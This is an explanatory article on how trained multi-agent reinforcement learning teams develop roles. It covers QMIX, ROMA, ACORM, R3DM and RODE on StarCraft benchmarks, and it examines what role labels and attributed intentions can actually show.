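# Explaining who does what, and why, in teams of trained AI agents: roles and intentions

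## What roles and intentions mean in a trained team

A learned agent team is a group of computer-controlled agents whose behavior comes from training, usually on a shared reward, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These teams are trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents improve by trial and error in one environment. They often develop a division of labor, in which members consistently do different things that serve the common task. People who watch recordings of a team then describe its members with words from human work, such as "healer", "scout" or "verifier", and explain their movements by what each agent is trying to do.

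In the computer game StarCraft II, on a map called MMM2, a trained team of one Medivac (a medical aircraft), two Marauders and seven Marines fights a slightly larger army controlled by the game's own script. Suppose a recording shows one Marine that keeps walking ahead and takes most of the enemy fire, another that hangs back and shoots from the edge of its range, and the Medivac hovering behind them and restoring their health. An observer asked who does what will probably answer "decoy, shooter, medic". If asked what each agent is trying to do, the observer may add that the first Marine is protecting the second.

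These answers are not equally well supported. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gave the Medivac healing actions in place of attacks, so "medic" was true before training began. The two Marines have the same body and the same actions. If they differ in a lasting way, the difference comes from training or from where they started. "Protecting" appears in neither the game's rules nor its reward.

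### One reward and many partial views

The usual formal model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The world is in some state that no agent sees in full. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, and all agents choose actions simultaneously. The joint action moves the world to a new state and yields one reward for the whole team. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it may depend only on that agent's own history of observations and actions. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward.

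Samvelyan and colleagues built SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, as a testbed for this model, with 14 small battles. Each unit is controlled by a separate agent that sees only within a distance of nine. It can shoot only to a distance of six, so it has to move into range before it can fire. It cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. The default reward counts damage to enemies and enemy units killed, with a bonus for winning.

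A Medivac's healing adds to that reward only indirectly, through the damage that the surviving Marines go on to do and through the victory, if it comes. The shared reward therefore specifies the team's goal but not what each member is trying to do. Any individual aim is either a by-product of training or something the observer supplied.

### Training together, acting apart

In most cooperative teams, the learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its local view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this arrangement, called centralized training with decentralized execution, as the dominant one for cooperative agents.

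QMIX is the standard example, and several of the role-learning methods build on it. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each agent has a network that gives a score Q_a to every action open to it. A second network, the mixing network, combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate Q_tot of how well the whole team will do. Training corrects Q_tot against the team's reward, and the correction flows back into the individual networks. One constraint holds the scheme together:

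∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

Raising one agent's score can never lower the team's estimate, so if every agent picks its own top-scoring action, the result is also the best joint action by the team's estimate. The mixing network can therefore be discarded after training.

The constraint limits how well QMIX can represent division of labor. Rashid and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The reward is 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if their choices differ. Each agent's best choice depends on what the other is choosing at the same moment, and QMIX cannot represent such a game exactly. Splitting up a job often has this form. For example, if one agent scouts, the other should guard. QMIX may still settle on one workable split, but it has no component that represents the split or the agents' roles.

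The individual scores are not individual aims either. Rashid and colleagues note that in a simpler predecessor, which just adds the scores up, a single agent's score does not by itself estimate any expected return. It becomes meaningful in combination with the others. The front Marine's network ranks moves and shots, but it contains no explicit goal such as "protect the second Marine".

Agents in a team also commonly share parameters, meaning that they all run the same neural network, which speeds up learning. They then differ only in their inputs, to which designers often add an identity number. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured how sharing affects specialization in a toy game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Over ten training runs with two agents, separate networks scored 0.88 on average, a shared network with identity numbers 0.64, and a shared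 network without them 0.50. With sixteen agents, the scores were 0.64, 0.13 and 0.06. When the game instead rewarded identical actions, the order reversed, and the shared network without identity numbers scored a perfect 1.00 at every team size.

Tessera and colleagues attribute the problem to conflicting updates. An update that pushes agent 1 toward its own specialty also shifts agent 2, because both use the same weights on similar observations. A shared network given only the identity number specialized better than one also given observations. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, likewise report that fully shared networks often collapse into uniform behavior. Division of labor in a recording therefore depends on the network design as well as the task, so a lack of visible roles is poor evidence that roles wouldn't help with the task.

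### Where the word comes from, and three things it now means

The idea of a role is much older than multi-agent software. Adam Smith's pin-makers are the standard example. In *Book I, Chapter 1* of *The Wealth of Nations*, published online by AdamSmithWorks, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it and a fourth points it, while an untrained man working alone could scarcely make one pin in a day. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) cites Smith along with studies of bees and ants, whose colonies also divide labor. It also describes many earlier multi-agent systems whose designers fixed the roles and their duties in advance, mostly for tasks with a clear structure.

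In that older software, a role's name could hardly be wrong, because it was shorthand for the designer's specification of what, say, a "buyer agent" was to do. In a trained team, the pattern of behavior comes first and someone has to name it afterwards. Researchers now use "role" for three different things, all of which involve a pattern of behavior that an agent can take up, keep for a while and hand over.

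**A hidden variable inside the policy.** In ROMA, a network turns each agent's current observation into a role embedding, a short list of numbers that then sets the weights of the agent's own policy. The embedding does something by construction, but nothing so far guarantees that it corresponds to a recognizable way of behaving. To encourage that, designers use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

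I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The difference, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the mutual information between X and Y. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates this with playing cards. Knowing a card's color halves the uncertainty about its suit, while knowing its face value doesn't reduce it. If X is an agent's role and Y is its trajectory (the recorded sequence of its observations and actions), mutual information of zero means that the role has no connection with what the agent sees and does. A high value means only that the two are related, so an embedding that merely encoded the agent's position on the map could score well.

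A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how badly a guessed distribution q fits when the true one is p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them can change its value. If you expect all four suits equally and the deck holds only red cards, the divergence is about 0.69. If you expect only red cards and the deck is full, it is infinite, because you had ruled out the black ones. Role-learning methods use KL divergence to pull one estimate of an agent's role toward another. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between how often two things actually occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated.

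**A restricted set of actions.** Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, let an agent pick a role every few time steps, and the role limits which actions it may take until the next pick. They form the sets by grouping actions with similar effects, using k-means clustering. K-means looks for K center points c_1 to c_K that make the average squared distance from each item to its nearest center as small as possible:

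(1/n) Σ_i min_k ‖x_i − c_k‖²

K-means assigns every item to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. It can stop at a solution that is not the best one. The analyst chooses K, the number of groups, and the algorithm will divide the data into K groups even if the data contains no real groups. An observer can learn from a role of this kind what an agent is allowed to do, but two agents with the same permissions may still behave quite differently.

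**A cluster of observed behavior.** Here a role is a label that an observer assigns to behavior. The observer records a team, summarizes each trajectory as a list of numbers, and groups the similar ones. The team may have learned with plain QMIX, without any role mechanism, and nothing inside any agent has to correspond to the groups. The observer can also choose the role names before looking at the data. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes work by Sukthankar and Sycara, who trained classifiers on simulated games to sort players into roles such as "scout" and "medic". Such a classifier always returns a name from its list, even if none of them fits.

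The three kinds of role can fail to match, even within a single battle. The front Marine's embedding might change with no visible effect, or two Marines with the same permitted actions might land in different behavior clusters. "The agent switched roles" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which kind of role.

### Roles, goals, plans and intentions

A role describes how an agent tends to behave over time. In Albrecht and Stone's account of plan recognition, a goal is the intended end-product of the actions seen so far, and a plan is the sequence of steps by which the agent intends to reach it. The Medivac can keep one role through a whole battle while its goal changes with every patient. Two Marines can have the same goal, such as killing one enemy Marauder, and reach it by different plans.

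Intention is the hardest of the four words to define. In ordinary use, it adds that the agent itself holds the goal and that the goal guides its actions. An observer of a trained team normally has only an attributed intention, which is a goal assigned to the agent because it fits the agent's behavior, whether or not anything inside the agent represents that goal. The front Marine's advance fits the goal of protecting the second Marine, but it fits the goal of getting into range equally well, since units see farther than they can shoot. The Marine may also be repeating an opening that happened to earn reward in training, regardless of who stands behind it.

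### Four tests for a role

A description of a team can fail in several ways, and avoiding one doesn't guarantee avoiding the others. Four questions cover most of these failures.

1. Recurrence: does the category come back when someone repeats the training from a new random starting point (a new seed)?
2. Prediction: does it predict behavior that played no part in forming it?
3. Intervention: does changing it change behavior?
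4. Naming: would independent people give it the same name?

Statisticians use a similar recurrence test for clustering. As von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability*, there is no known correct grouping to compare the results with, so people often check whether the same groups return on fresh data from the same source. Von Luxburg accepts that a completely unstable grouping deserves no further attention, but shows that a stable one can still be wrong. If the data form three groups and two of them lie close together, k-means with K = 2 will merge those two every time. For a trained team, fresh data can mean more battles by the same agents or battles by a newly trained team, which is a much harder test. A role that fails the harder test may still describe one particular team, but the task does not require it.

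Predictions need to be compared with a baseline, and that baseline can be high in SMAC. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their identity number and the time step. On several maps, these agents did as well as agents that could observe their teammates and enemies, and the approach failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. A version of QMIX with these restricted inputs performed well on MMM2, where its Medivac had to choose whom to heal without any information about anyone's health. A viewer of the recording could still easily have written that the Medivac "heals the most injured".

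A role label on such a map has to help predict behavior beyond what the clock, the identity number and the unit type already predict. Calling a Medivac a "medic" adds nothing to its unit type. Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which draws new team compositions and starting positions for every battle, so that a memorized sequence no longer works. Even then, a label computed from a recording cannot contain more information about later behavior than the recording itself, by a theorem that Chodrow sets out, the data processing inequality. At best, the label is a shorter description that loses little of that information.

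How an experimenter can intervene on a role depends on the kind of role. An experimenter can overwrite an embedding or force an agent onto another set of permitted actions, but cannot set a behavior cluster directly. The only option there is to change what seems to produce the cluster, for instance by swapping the two Marines' starting positions and watching whether the "decoy" role moves with the Marine or stays with the starting position. The behavior also has to change in the way the role's name implies, because almost any tampering with a network's inputs will disturb behavior somehow.

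The naming test checks only the label given to a pattern. If one person labels the front Marine "decoy" and another, who has not seen that label, writes "strays from the group", the pattern may still be real, but the purpose implied by "decoy" has no support. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because people who have played the same games share a vocabulary. Ten of them may all call the front Marine a "tank" because that is what players call whoever stands in front.

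## Training roles as hidden variables: ROMA and its successors

ROMA builds a hidden variable for roles into the agents' networks before training starts, and training determines what roles it represents. Wang and colleagues present it as the first attempt to learn roles with deep reinforcement learning, and several later methods set out to address its shortcomings. ROMA's training objective specifies some of the properties that an observer will later notice in the roles, so judging a claim such as "the team developed distinct roles" requires knowing what training rewarded.

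### From an observation to a policy

At every time step, a small network, the role encoder, reads an agent's current observation and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in three dimensions. One random draw from that distribution is the agent's role for the step:

(μ_i, σ_i) = f(o_i),  ρ_i ~ N(μ_i, σ_i)

A second network, the role decoder, takes the three numbers of ρ_i and outputs the weights for the last layer of the agent's action-scoring network. The earlier layers, which include a memory of what the agent has seen, are the same for every agent, so the role changes how an agent turns its memory into a ranking of actions. Two Marines with matching memories will rank actions in much the same way if their roles are close, but may rank them differently if their roles are far apart. The scores then go to a mixing network, as in QMIX.

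Because the role depends only on the current observation, it can change immediately when a Marine loses half its health. But it can also flicker from one step to the next, which makes learning unstable, and nothing so far ties similar roles to similar jobs. Wang and colleagues added a loss term for each of these two problems.

### The identifiability loss

A third network, the trajectory encoder q, guesses an agent's role from its history of observations and actions. The identifiability loss is the KL divergence between the role distribution that the role encoder computes from the current observation and the one that q computes from the history τ:

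L_I = average of D( p(ρ | o) ‖ q(ρ | τ, o) )

For two Gaussians with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. If the role encoder puts a Marine's role at 0 and the trajectory encoder puts it at 1, the loss is 0.5. At a distance of 2, it is 2. The same distance produces a larger loss when the distributions are narrower. At a variance of 0.1, the lowest that Wang and colleagues allow, a distance of 1 produces a loss of 5. Training moves both estimates closer together, which makes roles steadier because a role that is hard to predict from the agent's past has a high loss.

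Despite its name, a low identifiability loss is not evidence that roles carry information about behavior. Wang and colleagues derive the loss from the mutual information between an agent's role and its history, given the current observation. But the role encoder receives only the current observation, so the history adds no information about the role, as they note in their appendix. The mutual information is therefore exactly zero, regardless of training. The loss can only make the estimates of the role with and without the history agree, and an encoder that gave every agent the same role at every step would bring it to zero.

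### The specialization loss

The second term compares agents in pairs. For agents i and j, it uses two quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first, I_ij, is the mutual information between agent i's role and agent j's history, which is high when the two agents have similar roles. The second, d_ij, comes from a further network that takes both histories and outputs a dissimilarity. The two should add up to at least 1. Some invented numbers show how a pair can meet or miss that target:

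| Pair | I_ij | d_ij | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Marines firing side by side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Met, because the roles are similar |
| A Marine and the Medivac | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Met, because the behavior differs |
| Two Marines with unlike roles and like behavior | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Missed by 0.5 |

The third pair can close its gap from either side, but the two repairs do not cost the same. The loss that training minimizes is

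L_D = ‖D‖ − Σ min(I_ij + d_ij, 1)

where D is the table of all the dissimilarities and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. (In training, the trajectory encoder's estimate stands in for I_ij, which is too hard to compute.) If the team consisted of only the two Marines in the last row, the loss would start at −0.72. Raising I_ij to 0.8 would bring it down to −1.72, while raising d_ij to 0.7 would bring it only to −1.01. The loss thus favors shared roles and charges for every difference. The reward from the game pulls the other way wherever a shared role loses battles.

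The weak point is d_ij, the output of the dissimilarity network. The network is trained only on this loss, with no separate definition of different behavior, so it learns to give high values to pairs of agents whose roles reveal little about each other. Two agents that it rates as dissimilar may not look different to a person watching the battle.

On MMM2, the learned dissimilarity averaged 0.956 between agents of different unit types and 0.078 between agents of the same type. Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold on this number could be used to decide when a behavior counts as a role. The gap is wide, but it reproduces a distinction that the unit types already provided. The figures were also rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. If that rescaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, as it does in the loss, the figures show which pairs differ most but not how much they differ.

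The total loss adds both terms to L_TD, the ordinary error of QMIX's team estimate:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

Wang and colleagues used the same small weights on every map, 0.0001 for λ_I and 0.01 for λ_D. After training, the agents use only the role encoder, the role decoder and their action-scoring networks.

### What the experiments establish

Wang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on SMAC maps, including three new maps with larger teams. ROMA won clearly more often than QMIX and the other methods tested, and its lead tended to be larger in teams of more than ten agents.

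With both role losses removed, ROMA did worse than plain QMIX on two of three maps, and on MMM2 it never won a battle, so the role architecture doesn't help by itself. The specialization loss accounted for most of the improvement. The identifiability loss made training steadier on some maps but, used alone, raised performance only slightly. QMIX enlarged to about the same number of parameters still did worse than ROMA, so ROMA's advantage doesn't come from size. These comparisons don't show how well QMIX would perform if it were retuned.

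They support the claim that this pressure toward specialization produces better teams than the same network without it. The evidence about what the resulting roles are consists mostly of pictures. Because each role is only three numbers, Wang and colleagues could plot the roles directly, and they did so at selected moments of single battles.

In one battle, ten Marines face eleven. At the first step, the agents' roles correspond to their positions, and the Marines spread into an arc that brings as many of them as possible into range. By step 8, the roles correspond to remaining health, and the healthiest Marines move forward while the others back away and fire from a distance. At step 19, the roles correspond to both health and position. The roles of dead Marines form a separate cluster, which grows as the battle goes on.

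The first of these findings is close to inevitable. The ten Marines are identical and at full health when the battle starts, so their observations differ almost only by position. The pattern at step 8 is more informative, because the encoder used health when it didn't have to. But four moments from one battle cannot show how long an agent keeps a role, or whether the same grouping would appear in another battle.

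The captions also attribute intentions to the agents. In a later snapshot, the healthiest Marine advances on the enemy, and Wang and colleagues write that it does so "so that more seriously injured agents are protected". Neither the plot, which shows that the Marine has an unusual role, nor the screen, which shows it walking forward, establishes that purpose. On a map with explosive enemies, Wang and colleagues likewise describe two Zealots (melee fighters) as sacrifices because they go to the front one at a time while the rest of the team waits.

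They also plotted roles at three stages of training on MMM2. At the start the roles are random. By six million steps the Medivac's role has moved away from the rest, and the team is beginning to win. Over the next four million steps, the Marines' and Marauders' roles separate as well, and the win rate climbs. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization is indispensable to the improvement. The timing fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if the agents were getting better at using their different unit types and the role encoder reflected that. The ablations are better evidence because removing the pressure to specialize made performance fall.

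### Rewarding agents for being recognizable

If a plot of a trained team shows its roles in neat, separate groups, the task may consist of separate jobs, or training may have produced the groups because the loss rewarded them. In ROMA the second explanation always applies to some degree, since one loss rewards roles for being predictable from an agent's past and another shapes how similar any two agents' roles are. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) describes this whole line of work as treating role differentiation as a target of learning in addition to the team's return. Because neat groups are then a sign that the optimization worked, they cannot serve as independent evidence that the task has roles.

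The issue is easiest to see in a method with a blunter objective. Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to guess, from a single observation, which agent is looking at it. Each agent then receives the classifier's confidence in the right answer as a bonus on top of the team's reward r:

r + α p(i | o_i)

In a team of four, p is 0.25 for an agent whose observations could equally belong to any member, and 1 for an agent that the classifier identifies with certainty. With α at 0.2, one of the values they used, this adds 0.05 to the first agent's reward at every step and 0.2 to the second's. A small initial difference grows because an agent earns more by returning to places where the classifier already gives it a high probability, and those visits raise that probability further.

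If the agents start out too much alike, the loop has no differences to amplify. Jiang and Lu therefore added two terms to the classifier's training. One makes its predictions similar for observations that the same agent saw a few steps apart, and the other makes its predictions more confident. When all the agents started with identical weights, performance dropped considerably without these terms but hardly changed with them, so the method can create differences between agents that start out the same.

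These differences can help the team. In a maze game, four agents start in the center and must eat dots scattered over four rooms. Under QMIX, three agents learned to go to the same room. With the bonus and both extra terms, each agent went to a different room, and the team ate the most dots. The agents became easy to tell apart before the task reward rose.

When the bonus weight α was too large, agents concentrated on being distinctive and the team's score fell. In two larger games, a battle with 20 agents and a football game with 10, Jiang and Lu kept α small and reduced it to zero during training, because being different sometimes conflicted with succeeding. That schedule also suggests a test for built-in roles. If a division of labor survives long after the bonus has ended, it must at least be compatible with the task reward.

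This method produces something closer to an identity than a role. The classifier has one category per agent, so agents cannot share a category, and if one agent handed its category to another, both would lose their bonus. An agent can also earn the bonus by standing in a corner that no one else visits. ROMA at least lets several agents share a role and lets an agent change roles.

Jiang and Lu also raise two objections to ROMA. Its decoder may turn different roles into much the same policy, so agents whose roles look different in a plot may still behave alike. And agents that start with the same observation get similar roles, which makes it hard for them to split up. In Jiang and Lu's comparison, ROMA learned more slowly than QMIX with the recognition bonus.

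### Can a built-in role be a real one?

Rewarding agents for specializing can produce real specialists. When a factory pays its workers to specialize, the pay explains why they specialized, but their skills are still real. Another game in *The Emergence of Individuality* shows this for trained agents. Four firefighters share a water tank that starts with four units. Putting out one burning square uses one unit, and an agent can refill the tank only by going to a river and pumping. QMIX and MAAC, another standard training method, both ended up putting out four fires on average, as many as the initial water allows. MAAC with the recognition bonus did best. Two of its agents pumped water, and the other two fought fires in different areas.

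No team in this game can put out more than four fires unless somebody pumps. The rules alone establish that the task requires pumping, so "pumper" would be a sound description even though the bonus produced the pumpers. A built-in category can be real in this sense if we can check what it does without referring to the loss that produced it. ROMA's ablations provide only part of this evidence. They show that pressure toward specialization helps teams win battles, but not that any particular role, such as the advancing Marine's, contributes to winning.

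Division of labor can also appear without any such pressure. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained seven agents built on small language models to play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one barely moved. Training used no role labels and the objective didn't specify this split, so the split is evidence about the task.

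Agents trained with the same recipe can also divide work unevenly, as a cook and an assistant might, without depending on each other. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, one agent did most of the work, while 72% of its partner's choices were to wait. Yet the two never handed each other an item, and each could still deliver meals when the experimenters put it in the kitchen alone. In a second kitchen, whose layout forces the agents to cooperate, they did depend on each other, since neither could deliver anything alone.

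### ACORM: roles from the whole history

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticize ROMA for relying only on an agent's current observation. A Marine's current observation, for example, contains its health but not whether it has just retreated or just arrived. The paper's method, ACORM, uses a network with a memory to condense an agent's whole history into 128 numbers, and a second network to turn these into a role represented by 64 numbers.

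ACORM replaces ROMA's two losses with contrastive learning, a technique that pulls the representations of similar items together and pushes those of dissimilar items apart. It first has to decide which agents are similar. For that, it periodically runs k-means on the condensed histories and divides the team into K clusters, usually three. Agents in the same cluster count as similar and all others as dissimilar. With s as a learned similarity score between two roles, the loss for one agent is

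−log [ Σ_same e^s / ( Σ_same e^s + Σ_other e^s ) ]

For an agent with one teammate inside its cluster and one outside, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, if its role is equally similar to both of theirs. The loss falls to 0.13 if the similarity score is 2 for the teammate inside and 0 for the one outside.

ACORM also passes the roles to the mixing network through attention, which weights each agent's role by its relevance to the current state of the battle. Across five seeds, ACORM did better than QMIX and six other methods on all of the hardest SMAC maps, with its largest leads on MMM2 and two other maps. Removing either the contrastive loss or the attention lowered performance, but both reduced versions still beat QMIX by a good margin, so part of the gain does not depend on separating the roles.

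ACORM's role clusters are partly built in by its contrastive loss, which pushes roles apart according to the groups k-means finds. In a battle on MMM2 that Hu and colleagues plotted, the agents' condensed histories were still crowded together at steps 1 and 12, and k-means could separate them only moderately. Yet the roles computed from them formed clearly separate clusters, so most of the visible separation that early in the battle came from the loss. By step 40 the histories themselves had spread out into groups, and the role clusters were better grounded in the data.

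Agents moved between clusters during the battle. At first the two Marauders formed one group and most of the Marines another. By step 12 the Marauders had joined five Marines in an attack, while Marines 3 and 5, both badly hurt, formed a separate group. At step 40 Marine 3 was back among the attackers, and Marine 5 and the Marauders were dead. Hu and colleagues call the groups attacking, wounded and dead, and take them as proof that ACORM learns meaningful roles. Only "attacking" names something an agent does for the team. Dead agents do nothing, and although a wounded Marine may have a job, such as staying out of range until the Medivac reaches it, the clustering does not establish that.

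Hu and colleagues also interpret the attention weights. One part of the attention mechanism gives high weight to the Medivac and to badly hurt units, which they read as a pattern of injury and rescue. But the attention feeds the mixing network, which plays no part in choosing actions after training, so the weights show whose roles affected the estimate of the team's value rather than how the Medivac chooses which units to heal.

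Researchers choose the number of roles in ACORM, K, so a statement such as "this team has three roles" describes their choice. ACORM performed about equally well with K set anywhere from 2 to 5, apart from a small drop when a team of five had five clusters. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness, which is fair if the only goal is to win. They also show that the choice of K matters less than it seems. With three clusters, the Marines still formed healthier and weaker subgroups inside one cluster, and with five, the Marine clusters stayed close to one another. This is a reason to trust the distances between roles more than the boundaries between clusters.

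### R3DM: roles that should shape the future

Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) argue in *R3DM* that a role should affect what an agent does next. In their example, two drones start side by side and have two fires to put out. Their pasts are nearly identical, so a method that derives roles from the past will give them the same role, and both may fly to the same fire. *R3DM* keeps ACORM's clustering and contrastive loss and adds a second objective, the mutual information between an agent's role and its future trajectory, given its past. This splits into the role's effect on the agent's actions and its effect on what the agent then observes, and each part becomes a bonus reward.

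The action bonus compares an agent's action preferences under its own role with the average of its preferences under every role in the team. Suppose there are two agents and two actions. One agent chooses "left" with probability 0.9 under its own role, and would choose it with probability 0.1 under its teammate's role. The average is 0.5. The bonus is the KL divergence between the agent's preferences under its own role and that average, which is 0.37 here. If both roles led to the same preferences, the bonus would be zero.

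For the observation bonus, R3DM trains two models to predict an agent's next observation and gives only one of them the agent's role. The bonus is larger when the role improves the prediction. With both predictions weighted equally, if the model with the role assigns the actual next observation a probability of 0.6 and the other assigns it 0.3, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69.

In principle, this comes closer than ROMA to making roles pass two of the tests for a good description. The action bonus uses a small intervention. It holds an agent's past fixed, replaces its role with those of its teammates and measures how much its preferences change. This is directly relevant to the complaint that different roles may decode into the same policy. The observation bonus rewards prediction, although a role computed from an agent's past can at best summarize that past.

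"Future" here also means only the next step. Goel and colleagues found no significant benefit from looking two steps ahead, and performance fell at five and ten steps, probably because the models' prediction errors accumulate. A role that predicts an agent's next move may therefore be little help in predicting the rest of the battle. And since training rewards the role for changing action preferences, finding afterwards that it does so would again confirm only that the optimization worked.

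R3DM's results are good but uneven. Goel and colleagues compared it with six other methods on six difficult SMAC maps and six SMACv2 scenarios, using five seeds. They report final win rates up to 20% higher, citing one map from each benchmark. On SMAC, R3DM learned faster and won more often on three of the hardest maps. On SMACv2, its win rate matched ACORM's in two of the three five-against-five scenarios and was higher in the third. With ten agents against eleven, every method learned poorly, and R3DM had a slight lead in two of the three scenarios. Goel and colleagues also chose the bonus weights separately for each map, which Wang and colleagues did not do with ROMA.

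A version of R3DM without the contrastive loss still beat ACORM on the one map where Goel and colleagues tested it. The bonuses therefore account for much of the gain, which does not require cleanly separated roles. On the same map, using two to eight roles led to the same final performance, although learning was fastest with three. As with ACORM, the number of roles cannot be inferred from the win rate.

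Goel and colleagues illustrate the roles themselves with one battle played by each of two teams, one trained with R3DM and one with ACORM. They plot the roles at four moments using t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and keeps near neighbors together but often distorts larger distances. Both teams' roles form distinct clusters at the first step. By step 20, the ACORM agents are attacking as one group, and they later lose. In the R3DM team, one Stalker (a ranged fighter) draws three enemy Zealots away while its teammates split into two groups and defeat the rest of the weakened enemy team.

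The example shows that similarly tidy clusters at the start can precede very different behavior, which is a good reason not to read much into such plots. It is weaker support for the claim that R3DM's roles produced the maneuver. Testing that claim would require giving the Stalker a teammate's role mid-battle to see whether it still left the group, and then checking whether newly trained teams also use a decoy.

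Later work extends these designs to new settings. *CORD* (2025) objects that ROMA and RODE use their roles only inside a fixed team, and it trains role assignment to work with unfamiliar teammates. *ExRole* (2026) applies future-predicting roles to teams of language-model agents. Its encoder learns to predict an agent's next action, the usefulness of the evidence it will gather and the final return. Clustering then produces a library of roles that agents can use in later tasks. *ExRole* states that the names of these roles are interpretations of learned clusters. The decoy in R3DM's battle is also an interpretation. Training produced a Stalker that moves away from its team, which the experimenters described with the word "lures".

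## Training roles as sets of permitted actions: RODE

RODE defines a role as a set of actions that an agent may take for the next few steps. If an agent's current role permits only moving north or east, an observer can predict much of its behavior without a plot. In ROMA, ACORM and R3DM, by contrast, a role is a list of numbers, and an observer has to watch the agents to guess what the numbers mean.

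Wang and colleagues built RODE to speed up learning, and readable roles are a side effect. They object that ROMA searches for a division of labor while every agent can still take every action, which is slow on maps where good tactics are hard to find. On one such map, corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are weaker melee units. Each Zealot has 30 actions: four moves, stopping, doing nothing, and an attack on each of the 24 enemies. The team has 30⁶, or 729 million, joint choices at every step. RODE first sorts the actions into groups, then learns which agent should use which group.

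### How RODE builds a role

A network called the action encoder gives every action a a vector z_a of 20 numbers. Two predictors, p_o and p_r, then combine that vector with the agent's current observation o_i and the other agents' actions a_−i. The first guesses the agent's next observation and the second guesses the team's reward. Training minimizes the errors of both guesses:

L_e = average of Σ_i ‖ p_o(z_a, o_i, a_−i) − o_i′ ‖² + λ_e Σ_i ( p_r(z_a, o_i, a_−i) − r )²

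Here o_i′ and r are the observation and reward that actually followed, and λ_e is the weight of the reward error. Wang and colleagues set λ_e to 10. The predictors receive only the action's vector, not the action itself. Two actions can therefore share a vector without increasing the prediction error if they have the same consequences, but otherwise they need different vectors.

After 50,000 time steps of this, k-means sorts the vectors into clusters, and each cluster becomes the action set of one role. Any outlying action goes into every set, so that no role has only one action. The sets then stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts two million steps. Wang and colleagues choose the number of roles by hand, using three when all enemies are of one type, five when the types differ, and two when there is a single enemy.

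A second network, the role selector, assigns a role to each agent every few steps, usually every five. It condenses the agent's history τ into a vector z_τ of the same length as the action vectors. Each role also has a vector z_ρ, the mean of the vectors of its actions. The value of the role for that agent is the dot product of the two:

Q(τ, ρ) = z_τ · z_ρ

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 20, the history vector is (1, 2), and the two roles' vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4). The first role's value is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 0.5, and the second's is 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The agent takes the second role, and for the next five steps it can choose only from that role's actions. Because a role's vector is the average of its actions' vectors, the selector scores the role by the typical effect of its actions, and two roles with the same average always tie.

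Each role has a small network, called the role policy, that all agents in the role share. It scores each permitted action, again with a dot product. Agents pick their roles simultaneously and might all decide to attack the same enemies, so a QMIX mixing network combines their role values and is trained on the team's reward over the whole interval. Another mixing network combines the values of their individual actions.

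Wang and colleagues found that the interval between role choices had a significant influence on performance, with five or seven steps usually working well. The interval also affects what an observer sees, because an agent can choose the same role several times in a row but cannot drop one early. With a five-step interval, agents keep each role for at least five steps regardless of what they have learned.

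### How well it played

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared RODE with five other methods, including QMIX and ROMA, on all 14 SMAC maps with eight seeds each. In the preprint, RODE had the best median win rate on 10 maps, including all nine classed as hard or super hard. In the version published in 2021, the count was nine, including all five super hard maps. RODE typically needed more training than the other methods on the five easy maps. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can win those battles by simply walking up and fighting, so extra exploration is wasted.

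Other groups have had mixed results with RODE. In *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles*, Zeng, Peng and Li report an average win rate of 92.7% for RODE on super hard maps, against 70.3% for QMIX. On easy maps, RODE averages 93.5% and QMIX 98.4%. Both results fit the original account. But in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that RODE failed to learn efficient policies, which they attribute to the simplicity of its action encoder.

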